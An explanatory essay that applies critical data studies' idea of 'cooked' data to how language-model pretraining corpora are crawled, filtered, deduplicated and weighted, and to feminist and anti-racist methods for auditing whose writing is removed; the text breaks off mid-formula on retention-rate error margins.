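# "Cooked data" and language-model training text: can provenance audits show what was left out?

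## What does it mean to say that data are always "cooked"?

Researchers in critical data studies examine how people make data, for what purposes and with what effects. The field got its name in 2014 and draws on sociology, geography, media studies, anthropology and library science. Its members share the premise that data are never raw, because someone has always decided what to record, how to sort it and what to leave out. Their favourite metaphor for this is that data are always "cooked". The metaphor applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because companies and research groups build them from enormous collections of text, keeping some of what they find and discarding the rest.

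Rob Kitchin, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, has often argued that data are always cooked. In an essay for a general audience, Kitchin (2021) says that technical specifications, organisational routines and standards all shape data, and that people choose what to produce under the influence of "prevalent knowledge, established practices, cultural norms and intended uses". He contrasts this with the view, which he thinks universities, governments and businesses have mostly held, that data are a raw ingredient that researchers gather and then turn into knowledge. He adds that the cooking seldom goes to plan, and that data workers follow hunches and make compromises. He also calls data "engines rather than mirrors" because people act on the finished data.

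In *Critical Data Studies*, a dictionary of 413 terms, Kitchin (2025) writes under "cooked data" that assumptions and protocols shape the methods people use, that instruments come between the observer and the thing observed, and that someone then cleans the results. Changing an instrument's settings changes the accuracy of the data. Under "data" he also lists budgets, legal requirements and the intended purpose as influences, and concludes that people make data rather than capture them.

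The entry on "capta" traces *data* to a Latin verb meaning "to give" and *capta* to one meaning "to take". Strictly, data would be everything that one could record about a phenomenon, and capta the portion that someone does record, so the book should be called *Critical Capta Studies*. This account assumes a stock of potential data from which people take a share, which does not quite fit with the entry on cooked data, where data "do not pre-exist their collection". Both views are useful for text from the web. Web pages exist before anyone copies them, so one can in principle count how many a developer took and how many it left. But people also shaped the stock itself, since a web archive holds only what people wrote and put online, and of that only what the archive's operators chose to copy.

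Kitchin also describes two uses of the phrase "raw data". Some people mean data that nobody has processed since capture. Others also mean that the data are objective and free of values. He rejects both uses, but his objection applies mainly to the second. An engineer can correctly call web pages raw because they haven't been filtered yet, but would be wrong to infer that they are a neutral sample of what people write.

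Ivo Furman (2026), in a review titled *Rob Kitchin, Critical Data Studies*, praises the book's clarity but observes that its short entries compress debates and cite few sources. The entries are good evidence of how the field uses its terms, but much weaker evidence that the field's claims are correct.

### Where the metaphor comes from

Geoffrey Bowker, a scholar of how the sciences store and classify information, wrote in *Memory Practices in the Sciences* (2005) that raw data is "both an oxymoron and a bad idea". Keith's page on scientific metaphors, *raw data should be carefully cooked*, quotes the rest of the sentence, which says that data "should be cooked with care". Bowker therefore accepted cooking and wanted it done carefully. Some data workers cook data well and others badly, a difference that the phrase "raw data" hides.

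Bowker's remark supplied the title for *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), a collection of historical essays. In their introduction, Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson argue that interpretation enters at the start of work with data, since somebody has to imagine a thing as data before anyone can collect it. They compare data to photographs, which depend on where the photographer stands and points the camera, even though photography struck early observers as nature drawing itself. They insist that they are not calling objectivity bad or mythical.

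Their volume gives two examples. Nineteenth-century craniologists measured the capacity of human skulls by filling them with beans, buckshot and sand, and worried when no two men got the same result. They later tried water, partly because it can't be packed more tightly, as beans can. This removed a source of error, but many of them were still measuring skulls because they hoped capacity might measure racial difference. In the other example, the Grimké sisters, American abolitionists, compiled advertisements for runaway slaves from Southern newspapers as evidence against slavery. Slaveholders had placed the advertisements to recover people they claimed as property, but by selecting and sorting them, the sisters turned the same words to the opposite purpose.

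In *Society and Space* (2014), the geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher, who gave critical data studies its name, criticized the enthusiasm for "big data", the vast running records that phones, shops and social media generate. Following the earlier critics danah boyd and Kate Crawford, they trace this enthusiasm to a mythological belief in quantification. They argue that engineers define the fields and accuracy of any dataset to suit a project, and they ask a question that is mostly implicit in Kitchin's later entries: "What is quantified, stored, and sorted? What is discarded?" If three people click "like" on the same post, one out of agreement, one out of irony and one out of pity, the database stores three identical likes. People who never tweet do not appear in a study of tweets. Dalton and Thatcher also go beyond selection to ask about power, including whose data these are, on what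 terms people collect them and to what ends.

In *Toward Critical Data Studies* (2018), Kitchin and Tracey Lauriault locate this selection nearly everywhere in what they call a "data assemblage", the technical systems, people and institutions that produce, manage and use a body of data. Their table of its parts has eleven headings, including systems of thought, finance, law and standards, infrastructure, working practices and markets. In a census, their example, many parties negotiate the questions and argue over the cost, legal frameworks govern how officials run it, and other bodies use the results for their own purposes. Some of the people counted have campaigned against the undercounting of Irish ethnicity in the United Kingdom and for censuses to take account of women's unpaid work. Kitchin and Lauriault describe the data held in data infrastructures as "cooked to some recipe by chefs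 embedded within institutions" that have their own goals.

A list that runs from ideology to buildings and word of mouth is more useful as a checklist than as an explanation, since such things affect almost any human undertaking. Someone using it to find out why a body of text contains what it does would look at the budget and the lawyers' advice as well as the code.

### Training text as data

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "uncooked" might become "un" and "cooked". The model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a developer runs the model over a large body of text, the pretraining corpus ("corpus" is simply the linguist's word for a collection of texts), and adjusts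 the parameters step by step so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that in fact come next. In symbols, the procedure looks for parameters that make

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

as small as it can, where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability that the model gives it after the preceding tokens, and the sum runs over the corpus. Later phases train the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

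Each page in the corpus adds terms to the formula's sum, and a discarded page adds none, so the developer's decision to keep or drop a page amounts to giving it a weight of one or zero.

Much of the text comes from web crawls, in which a program fetches pages, saves copies and follows their links to further pages. Most open pretraining corpora start from an archive of crawled pages published by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. Developers then apply filters, which are rules or models that determine whether a piece of text stays in. For example, a developer might drop all pages under a certain length, or all pages that contain a word on a blocklist. Many filters are classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. A classifier gives each page a score, and the developer sets the threshold for keeping it. Quality filters keep text that scores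 as well written, informative or similar to a chosen reference text, while harm filters remove text that scores as toxic, hateful or sexual.

Kitchin's vocabulary applies easily to training text. Most of the people who wrote the pages were doing something other than making data, such as arguing on a forum or trying to sell a car. Their writing becomes data when an engineer treats it as material for prediction, much as the slaveholders' advertisements became evidence when the Grimkés compiled them. The cooking also follows a recipe, which in this case is written down in code.

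### A weak claim and a strong one

"Data are always cooked" can be read in two ways. On a weak reading, every dataset results from selection, since someone recorded some things and not others. On a strong reading, those selections also reflect values and serve some people's interests better than others'.

Writers in the field move between the two readings without always saying so. Kitchin's entry on cooked data needs only the weak reading. If a technician changes an instrument's settings, the precision of the data changes, and politics need not be involved. In his entry on data politics, he makes the stronger claim that data reflect "the values and politics of those that produce and use them". Under "curation", he calls the choices people make in selecting material inherently political, even if they claim to be objective. The stronger claim needs a further argument, because a choice can be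 arbitrary, or forced by a broken sensor, without favouring anyone.

The weak reading has the opposite problem, because it looks like a truism. Gitelman and Jackson raise this objection themselves, writing, "It is unlikely that anyone could disagree". There is some evidence that they are right. A member of a Rice University library team studying how faculty share their data was pleasantly surprised that most natural scientists who think about data professionally already seemed to know that data come cooked. The report appeared in a 2016 blog post for CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and technology. Engineers who build corpora presumably also know that data are cooked, since they write the filters that select the text.

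Gitelman and Jackson reply that people can agree with a truism and still forget it, just as they keep buying "jumbo shrimp" although they can see that the phrase is a contradiction in terms. People who want more and more data can likewise start to assume, without noticing, that data are neutral. Gitelman and Jackson therefore intend their title to remind readers of the truism and prompt them to ask how people cooked each dataset in its particular circumstances. David Moats makes a similar defence in his review *Rob Kitchin, 'The Data Revolution'*, writing that the thesis is a "starting assumption" for critical researchers but that too few practitioners heed it.

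Neither Moats nor the CASTAC author counted how many practitioners take the point seriously, so the number is unknown. Whatever it is, the reply concedes a good deal, because if the slogan's value lies in prompting an enquiry, the enquiry has to supply the information. If all data are cooked, calling a corpus cooked tells people nothing more than calling it a corpus.

For the strong reading to be informative about a particular dataset, an enquiry must first identify a definite choice, such as a threshold or blocklist, and an alternative the developer could have used. It usually also needs evidence that the choice affected some groups' writing more than others'. In an invented example, a filter keeps 80 of every 100 pages by journalists and 30 of every 100 by teenagers. This gap in retention rates shows that selection was uneven, but it does not establish the strong reading, because the teenagers'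 pages might contain more spam or more duplicates. The enquiry must also connect the gap to a judgment about which writing is worth having. Evidence for that connection could come from the developer's stated reasons, the examples used to train the classifier, or a comparison of pages that differ in little except who wrote them.

A claim about interests requires still more, because one has to say who gains or loses. Kitchin's entry on training data gives an example, though it concerns images rather than text. Facial recognition systems have misidentified Black people at high rates, which he attributes largely to training images that consisted mainly of white faces. Both the imbalance in the images and the harm can be counted, and the first plausibly led to the second.

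Under these tests, the charge of unequal treatment is false of a filter if two groups' pages survive it at the same rate, or if the gap closes once similar pages are compared, however cooked the corpus may be. A critical scholar could fairly answer that even-handed filters carry values too, since a rule that removes everybody's jokes expresses a view about jokes. But the evidence for that has to come from the developer's reasons, because survival rates don't show them. If the strong reading holds that every dataset serves some interest no matter what anyone finds, it is no more informative than the weak one.

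Data can be cooked without anyone having done something wrong. Removing spam, for example, involves a value judgment, but few readers would object to it.

### Provenance and audit

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who produced them and what people have done to them since. An audit systematically examines something against records or a standard, and a provenance audit examines a dataset's recorded sources, terms of use and processing history. Kitchin has entries on both provenance and data audits, but in each he discusses a purpose other than finding what is missing.

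Kitchin treats provenance mainly as a ground for trust. Knowing who made a dataset and how helps a user judge whether the provider follows sound procedures. People trust a national statistics office's data because the office has to meet international standards. They may have less confidence in data from a lone individual or a crowd of volunteers, because fewer people oversee the work. This is sensible, but it has no bearing on omission. Kitchin's own examples of the "uncounted", the people whom datasets leave out, include undocumented migrants and homeless people, and a census with impeccable provenance could still miss them.

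A data audit, in Kitchin's sense, is an inventory. The auditor finds out what data an IT system holds, traces their lineage and may check that the published figures match the source. A thorough audit records the creator, source, date, format, coverage, language and rights for each variable. Outsiders can do a rough audit using what an organisation publishes. Kitchin suggests, for example, that one could identify much of the data a property consultancy holds from its market reports and website. Of the recorded items, coverage comes closest to showing what is missing. If a dataset covers one city, a reader can infer that other cities are missing. But coverage describes the outer limits of the data, not the gaps within them. A corpus recorded as "English, 2013 to 2024" may have lost most of its pages in some variety of English without any change to that record.

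Kitchin discusses absence elsewhere in the book. Under "gaps and exclusions" he distinguishes data deliberately left out because of what they might show from data that nobody thought to collect and data that cost too much to produce. He then refers readers to completeness and the uncounted, but not to provenance or audits. Feminist and anti-racist scholars have developed methods for finding such gaps, largely separately from provenance record-keeping.

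An inventory of a finished pretraining corpus can list every surviving page, with its source and licence. To find out what a filter removed, an auditor also needs a list of the pages that went into the filter, and has to compare the two lists group by group.

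## How is a pretraining corpus made, and where does text drop out?

Text passes through about ten stages before entering a pretraining corpus, and some of it drops out at each. Dalton and Thatcher asked what people quantify, store, sort and discard, and the same four acts appear in Kitchin's entries. The stages match these acts fairly well, although a single quality filter can score, sort and discard text in one pass. Crawling is mostly storing. Quantifying begins when software turns a page into countable text, and continues whenever a program scores that text. Developers sort pages by language, topic and score, then discard those on the wrong side of a threshold.

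A filter's candidate pool is the text available before it runs. The text it keeps becomes the next filter's pool, so a page has to pass every filter to reach the final corpus.

### What the archive never holds

Most speech never becomes text. Much writing stays in letters, private messages and unscanned books, and communities that mostly talk rather than write leave little on the web to collect. A filter audit can't detect this loss because the missing material was never in the pool being filtered. When developers add material from outside ordinary web pages, they tend to add published prose. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists two collections of books in the training mixture for OpenAI's GPT-3. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model that the Allen Institute for AI released with its data and code, reports a separate crawl of academic sites and paper repositories that yielded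 108 million PDF documents.

Common Crawl chooses among web pages by counting links. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer and read its mailing list and technical documents. Since 2017, he found, the crawl has relied almost entirely on harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to all the others in the network of links. The standard formula is

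H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from site y to site x, and the sum runs over all other sites. A site with three direct links and ten more sites two links away scores 3 + 10/2 = 8. A site with a higher score is more likely to get into a crawl, and the crawler copies more of its pages. It takes only a sample from each site, and even Wikipedia is there only in part.

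In August 2023 Common Crawl's database held 25 billion addresses, but a monthly crawl stops at about three billion pages. The software favours addresses that are new or that it hasn't fetched for a while, though about half of each month's addresses have appeared in an earlier crawl. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in "more junk". The limit is therefore deliberate, and it relies on links as a sign of a page's worth. Baack argues that the automated selection makes content from "digitally marginalized communities" less likely to enter. This is plausible because a site that few others link to scores low, but he worked from interviews and documents and did not count any community's pages. He also reports that most of the archive is in English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve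 it their English version.

Outsiders can check some of this in Common Crawl's public index, where anyone can enter a site's address and see which of its pages a given crawl captured.

Other sites are missing because their owners block the crawler. An owner can list what crawlers may not fetch in a file called robots.txt, which Common Crawl obeys. Facebook blocked the crawler long ago, and The New York Times and other publishers have since done so to keep their work from AI companies. Between April 2023 and April 2024, new restrictions covered roughly 5 per cent or more of all tokens in three widely used corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and roughly 25 per cent or more of the tokens from the most important sites in those corpora. The restrictions therefore most affect the prominent sites that link-counting favours, and publishers rather than developers decide to impose them.

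### From web page to plain text

A crawl saves a page's code, and an extraction program then has to pick out the writing and drop the menus, advertisements and footers. *FLUX* (2026) compares two common extractors. Trafilatura produces cleaner text but keeps less of it, while Resiliparse is faster and keeps more text, along with more clutter. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made plain text, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026) explains that the developers of a Turkish model rejected it because it still contains menus. If an extractor mistakes a comment thread for clutter, it removes the comments but the page still counts as kept, so a retention rate measured in pages doesn't show the loss. Extraction can also lose mathematical notation, so Olmo 3's developers added a set of mathematical web pages that another team had reprocessed to preserve it.

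A language classifier usually comes next. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes a pipeline built at Facebook that scores each page between 0 and 1 for each of 176 languages. The pipeline files the page under the language with the highest score, or discards it if that score is 0.5 or lower. It could therefore discard a page that mixes two languages, or one in a dialect that rarely appears in the classifier's training text.

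Developers who want only English deliberately discard far more text. For *Dolma* (2024), requiring an English score of at least 0.5 removed 61.7 per cent of web pages by size. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) kept 48 per cent of its documents after this stage, and language identification accounted for most of the loss. Languages other than English start from a much smaller base. According to *From Data to Device* (2026), the developers of a German-first model found that 0.83 per cent of documents in one crawl passed the language filter. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus that keeps only web pages classed with high confidence as English or Chinese.

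By comparison, the English filter in *Olmo 3* removed only 2.4 per cent of the starting pool, because it ran late. The developers put it near the end to save computing time, after other rules had already removed almost four-fifths of the documents. It removed between 11 and 12 per cent of the documents that reached it. Earlier rules had presumably removed much of the foreign-language text already. For example, a very short page in Portuguese is counted under the length rule if that rule runs first. When filters only accept or reject whole pages, changing their order changes which filter is recorded as removing a page, but not which pages survive. A table of removals by step therefore doesn't reliably show which rule excludes whose text.

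The order of the steps affects the outcome if a step alters the text. Wenzek and colleagues delete repeated paragraphs before they identify languages, because many non-English pages carry English cookie notices. When they identified languages first, the classifier labelled many pages in smaller languages as English, or discarded them because it found no clear language.

### Rules of thumb and blocklists

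Simple rules about length and symbols come next. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the conventional ones, which drop a page if it has 50 words or fewer, is less than 80 per cent alphabetic, or has more than one symbol for every ten words. Baack mentions another common rule, which keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. Such rules catch error messages and garbled pages, but they would also catch many short posts, lists and poems, and messages from people who leave out full stops. In Olmo 3's pipeline, the length rules alone removed 103.4 billion documents, 40.4 per cent of the pool, and the symbol rules removed another 22.1 per cent.

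The cut-offs greatly affect how much text is kept. Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, applied the conventional rules and a relaxed set to the same 39.1 billion documents. The conventional rules kept 12.7 billion (32.6 per cent), and the relaxed ones kept 34.2 billion (87.3 per cent). They relaxed the rules because the old ones removed scientific pages full of formulas. They lowered the alphabetic minimum from 80 to 26 per cent and exempted only pages labelled as mathematics, science or code from these rules altogether. An auditor can see the choice, the alternative and the stated reason, which reflects a judgement about which writing is worth rescuing. But Li and colleagues sort the pages by subject and do not measure the effect by author.

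Blocklists filter pages by web address or by word. Address lists mostly target spam and pornography and remove comparatively little, 0.9 per cent of the pool for Olmo 3 and 5.5 per cent for CuraWeb. The list for *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* also blocked common high-quality sources, presumably because developers tend to add those separately, so a site's absence from web data doesn't always mean that someone judged it to be poor. Word lists are more disputed. Google's C4 corpus left out every page containing a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities, which also removed innocuous pages from LGBTQIA+ communities.

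### Scoring quality against a reference

OpenAI filtered web text for GPT-3 with a classifier that scored each page by its resemblance to reference text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier from the published description. They took 240 million words from books, Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and labelled them as good examples. They labelled another 240 million words, drawn at random from Common Crawl, as bad ones. The classifier turns each page into a list of numbers, x, that records which words and short sequences of words occur in it, and computes

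score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where w holds a weight for each word or sequence and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until reference text scores near 1 and ordinary web text near 0. The rebuilt version sorted 91.7 per cent of unseen documents correctly.

Each page's label came from its source, not from anyone reading and rating it, so an excellent essay in the random sample counted as a bad example and a clumsy Wikipedia article counted as a good one. The score therefore measures resemblance to a few sources. These sources are narrower than their size suggests. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 per cent of the sites in OpenWebText supply 75 per cent of its documents.

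GPT-3's developers did not simply cut off the low scores. As *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) sets out the rule, the software draws a random number τ for each page and keeps the page if τ is greater than 1 − score. The number comes from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. If the distribution starts at zero, a page's chance of survival is

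(2 − score)^−α

where a higher α makes the filter stricter. With α at 3, a page that scores 1 always survives, one that scores 0.5 has a 30 per cent chance, and one that scores 0 still has a 12.5 per cent chance. The lottery lets in some text that looks nothing like the reference.

*The Pile* (2021), an open corpus whose developers copied this rule, reports that the share of documents kept falls from 59 per cent when α is 1 to 24 per cent when α is 3 and 6 per cent when α is 9. The developers chose 3 because it cut their sample to "the size we needed". The amount of text they discarded therefore depended on a size target, while the reference texts determined which text was most likely to go. For GPT-3, filtering reduced 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 per cent.

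A perplexity filter needs no examples of bad text. Wenzek and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia that predicts each token from the four before it, and then measured how badly it predicts a web page. The standard definition of perplexity is

PP = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | wₜ₋₄, …, wₜ₋₁) )

where N is the number of tokens in the passage, wₜ is the token at position t and p comes from the small model. This is the pretraining sum again, averaged over the tokens and converted back from logarithms. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. Lower values mean that the text is more like Wikipedia.

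Wenzek and colleagues trained separate models for 48 languages and divided each language's pages into three equal parts, which they called head, middle and tail. Each language has its own cut-offs because the models are not comparable. The English model was trained on about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one. Because the parts are equal, a third of the pages in every language are in the tail, however good they are.

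Journalism and other well-written text ended up mostly in the head. The tail contained lists of keywords, but also valid writing whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, such as "blog comments with spoken-like text" and specialised forums full of jargon. Wenzek and colleagues therefore sorted the pages without discarding any, and let users of the data decide what to drop. They found some support for the ranking in a test of verbal analogies, where numerical representations of English words learned from the head scored 77.9, against 62.0 for those learned from the tail. A developer who wants to do well on such tests has a reason to drop the tail, but analogy scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles the tail's conversational writing.

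### Duplicates and weights

Web crawls contain the same text many times, and developers remove most of the copies. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, most pipelines represent each document as a set of short overlapping word sequences and estimate what share of two documents' sequences appears in both. Olmo 3's developers looked for pairs that share about 80 per cent of their sequences. Removing exact copies reduced the corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion.

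Removing duplicates mostly does no harm to anyone's representation, since one copy of the wording survives. But it erases the addresses of the discarded copies and how often people copied a text, which *Olmo 3* treats as a weak sign of quality. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) drops whichever duplicate ranks lower by source and quality. If a national site reprints a local newspaper's article, the article might survive only under the national site's address, and an auditor who counted sources would think the local paper's reporting was missing.

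Software also removes some pages because it wrongly identifies them as copies. The Beam developers say they accept some false positives at scale. Li and colleagues tested a newer method that looks for pages with nearly the same meaning. Even among the pairs it rated most similar, 37.5 per cent weren't duplicates. They reduced this to 28 per cent by requiring several matches before deleting a page. They argue that technical pages are especially at risk because they share so much terminology.

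Finally, developers decide how often to train the model on each source. For GPT-3 they set Common Crawl's share of training at 60 per cent and Wikipedia's at 3 per cent, although the Common Crawl portion was more than a hundred times larger. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. Baack writes that more than 80 per cent of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl, which matches its share of the available tokens rather than its share of training.

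Olmo 3's developers chose their mixture weights by experiment. They trained many very small models on different mixtures, scored them on a set of tests and used the results to predict the best mixture. The tests emphasised science, medicine, mathematics and programming, and the winning mixture greatly increased the share of pages on science and software. When the developers changed the tests, the best mixture changed too. Within each subject, they then repeated the pages with the highest quality scores. In an example they give, the bottom 40 per cent are left out and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. Of the 9.67 billion web documents that passed every filter and duplicate check, 3.15 billion reached the final mixture, so a list of the filters would not account for the loss of the other two-thirds.

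### How recent recipes differ

Developers have changed their idea of good text since GPT-3. Two widely used corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, each rely on a single strict quality classifier. FineWeb-Edu's selects for educational value. Olmo 3's developers followed DCLM and trained theirs to recognise text that resembles instructions with model answers, or posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and they added chatbot conversations to the training examples. A page now scores well if it reads like a helpful reply, whereas GPT-3's filter favoured pages that resembled books, an encyclopedia or popular links.

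The two fullest recent accounts give the number of documents left after each step, in billions:

| Step | *Olmo 3* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 252.6 | 184.9 |
| 1 | 38.7 after blocklists, rules and language filter | 41.4 after exact copies |
| 2 | 12.8 after exact copies | 39.1 after address blocklist |
| 3 | 9.8 after near-copies | 34.2 after relaxed rules |
| 4 | 9.7 after repeated passages | 23.2 after quality scores |
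| 5 | 3.2 after weighting | 8.0 after near-copies |
| 6 | | 6.4 after copies in meaning |

About 1 per cent of Olmo 3's starting documents reached the final mixture. The starting pool held many copies of the same pages, so this figure doesn't measure how much of people's writing was lost.

Li and colleagues object to the single strict classifier because it narrows the range of subjects. In samples of 50 million documents, the three largest subject categories made up 48.2 per cent of FineWeb-Edu and 26.5 per cent of CuraWeb. They also trained identical three-billion-parameter models on CuraWeb, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, which averaged 48.1, 46.3 and 44.3 per cent respectively on ten standard tests. CuraWeb is their own corpus, and the tests mostly cover academic knowledge and reasoning. Even so, the result counts against any claim that the conventional thresholds are technically necessary.

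CuraWeb later removes much of the text that its relaxed rules let through. Its developers had OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o label half a million documents, then trained a small model to imitate the labels. They use this small model to remove pages that fall short on any one of writing, coherence, completeness or safety. Pages from online communities and about games fail more often than average. The developers then sample the remaining pages in a way that favours knowledge and educational value.

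### How small losses compound

Each filter works on what the previous one kept, so modest differences in the share of pages kept from each group can add up to a large one. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 pages in the candidate pool. Three successive filters keep 90, 80 and 70 per cent of A's pages and 95, 90 and 85 per cent of B's, which leaves 504 pages from A and about 727 from B.

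| | A's pages left | B's pages left | A's rate compared with B's at this filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| After filter 1 | 900 | 950 | 5 per cent lower |
| After filter 2 | 720 | 855 | 11 per cent lower |
| After filter 3 | 504 | 727 | 18 per cent lower |

Overall, 50.4 per cent of A's pages survive, compared with 72.7 per cent of B's. A's retention is therefore 31 per cent lower than B's, although the gap at any single filter is no more than 18 per cent. A's share of the two groups' text falls from half to 41 per cent. An auditor who tested each filter separately might judge every gap tolerable and miss their combined effect.

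Multiplying the rates is correct only if each rate applies to the pages that survived the step before. Auditors often have the rate for each filter run alone on the full pool instead, and the share of pages that survives then depends on how far the filters reject the same pages. If the third filter alone would reject every page that A loses, 70 per cent of A's pages survive. If no page fails more than one filter, only 40 per cent do. For B the corresponding figures are 85 and 70 per cent. The same six rates could therefore leave A level with B or 53 per cent behind. To find out which, an auditor has to follow the same pages through the whole pipeline, with the group recorded for each, but the published counts for Olmo 3 and CuraWeb are totals or breakdowns by subject.

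## How do feminist and anti-racist methods look for what is missing?

Finding out whose writing a filter removed requires deciding which groups to look for and what to compare the corpus with. Feminist and anti-racist scholars have examined both decisions closely, though mostly for censuses, police records and photographs rather than web text, and they offer principles more often than instructions. Their work still supports four procedures: comparing a corpus with an outside population, comparing text before and after a filter, asking members of a group how they appear, and reading developers' documentation.

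### The ideas behind the procedures

In a 1988 essay, the feminist philosopher Donna Haraway argued that all knowledge is "situated", meaning it comes from people in a particular time, place and social position. She called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". Kjær, Ojala and Henriksen explain in *Absent Data* that she wanted researchers to stay accountable for how they learn to see. She didn't conclude that one view is as good as another. Someone performs the god trick when they call a web crawl a sample of human language without saying who wrote the pages or whose links led the crawler to them.

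The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989. One of the cases she discussed was a suit that Black women brought against General Motors. The court refused to consider race and sex together. It rejected the charge of sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, even though all of them were white. Considering one category at a time had hidden what happened to Black women.

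Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein applied both ideas to data in *Data Feminism* (2020). Under its seven principles, people who work with data should study who holds power, oppose its unequal distribution, question two-way divisions such as male and female, and treat feeling and bodily experience as sources of knowledge. They should also consider the context in which data arose, draw on many perspectives and credit everyone whose work went into a dataset. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) restate these principles and tentatively add two more, on environmental impact and consent. They apply the principle about context most directly to training data, which they regard as a product of unequal social relations. They also hold that outliers in language reveal more than points near the centre. Someone who accepted this would start with the "tail" from Wenzek and colleagues'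 perplexity filter, which contains the text least like Wikipedia.

The book also examines why some data don't exist. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) retells the book's example from maternal health, in which companies can make money from knowing that a woman is pregnant but not from counting the women who die. The artist Mimi Ọnụọha made such gaps visible in *The Library of Missing Datasets*, a filing cabinet of empty folders, each labelled with the name of a dataset that nobody had compiled. She calls a dataset missing when it "does not exist, but it should".

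The 2024 essay *Missing Data*, by Jungs de Almeida, Klein and D'Ignazio, widens this definition to cover data that are sparse, neglected, hard to get or deliberately removed, provided that people have demanded them. Missing data therefore involve a relationship between groups, in which one holds another responsible for the gap. In 2021, for example, 11 of Brazil's 26 states did not collect or did not share the race of the people their police had killed. In the other states' data, 81.5 per cent of the victims were Black. When institutions won't collect data, campaigners sometimes do it themselves, producing what the essay calls counterdata. A gap isn't always harmful, since some communities the essay describes keep data from the state to protect themselves.

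A table of what each quality filter removed, broken down by group of author, fits Ọnụọha's definition of a missing dataset much better than the discarded text does. That text is not missing in her sense, because it existed and the developer had a copy.

### Comparing a corpus with an outside population

The simplest comparison divides a group's share of the corpus by its share of some outside population:

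representation ratio = share of corpus ÷ share of reference population

A ratio of 1 means the group appears in proportion to its share of the population, and a lower ratio means it is underrepresented. The auditor needs a sample of the finished corpus, a way to tell which group wrote each page, and population statistics. The auditor doesn't need the discarded text, which makes this procedure attractive to outsiders.

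In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) tried to identify whose English was missing from WebText, the corpus on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. WebText held 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. OpenAI had not released it, so Jo and Gebru could not count its authors and looked at Reddit's users instead. A 2013 survey had found that users in the United States were more likely to be male, young and urban. Jo and Gebru therefore listed people whose English the corpus probably lacked, including older and rural Americans, people with little internet access and residents of immigrant neighbourhoods.

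The inference is weaker than it looks, because the survey describes the people who posted the links, not those who wrote the linked pages. A 20-year-old man might well link to a newspaper column by a 70-year-old woman. The survey is better evidence about which topics the corpus covers, which is what Jo and Gebru mostly emphasize.

Even with a full count of authors, whether a corpus underrepresents a group depends heavily on the reference population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people over 65 wrote 6 per cent of a corpus, and that they make up 18 per cent of adults, 12 per cent of internet users and 5 per cent of people who publish on the web. Their share of the corpus is then a third of their share of adults, half their share of internet users and 1.2 times their share of people who publish. People sometimes also dispute the reference figures. After Argentina's dictatorship fell,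 the state published a list of 8,961 disappeared people, while the mothers' and grandmothers' organisations put the number at 30,000.

Jo and Gebru borrow a partial remedy from archives, which publish mission statements setting out what they intend to collect. They drafted one for an imagined corpus of colloquial American English "across class, education levels, age, and immigration status". If a developer adopted it, an auditor could check the corpus against the developer's own standard and would not have to defend a choice of reference population. A developer who promises only a large and varied body of text gives an auditor much less to check.

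A low ratio also doesn't show where the loss occurred. It can be low because old women's letters stayed in drawers or because a length filter removed their blogs.

### Comparing text before and after a filter

An auditor attributes a loss to a particular filter by comparing each group's retention rate, the share of its pages that survive the filter. The auditor needs either the candidate pool and the filter's output, or a working copy of the filter and a similar pool to run it on. Gururangan and colleagues made such a copy by rebuilding GPT-3's classifier from its published description.

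Crenshaw's argument gives a reason to examine the categories in combination. In the invented example below, each of the four groups has 1,000 pages in the pool, and the figures show the percentage of each group's pages kept.

| | Origin A | Origin B | Both origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Men | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Both genders | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The filter removes twice as many pages by women of origin B as by women of origin A, but an auditor who compared only women with men, or only origin A with origin B, would find no difference.

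Crossing has a statistical price. Two genders, five origins and four age bands make 40 groups, some of them tiny. The usual margin of error for a retention rate p measured on n pages is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

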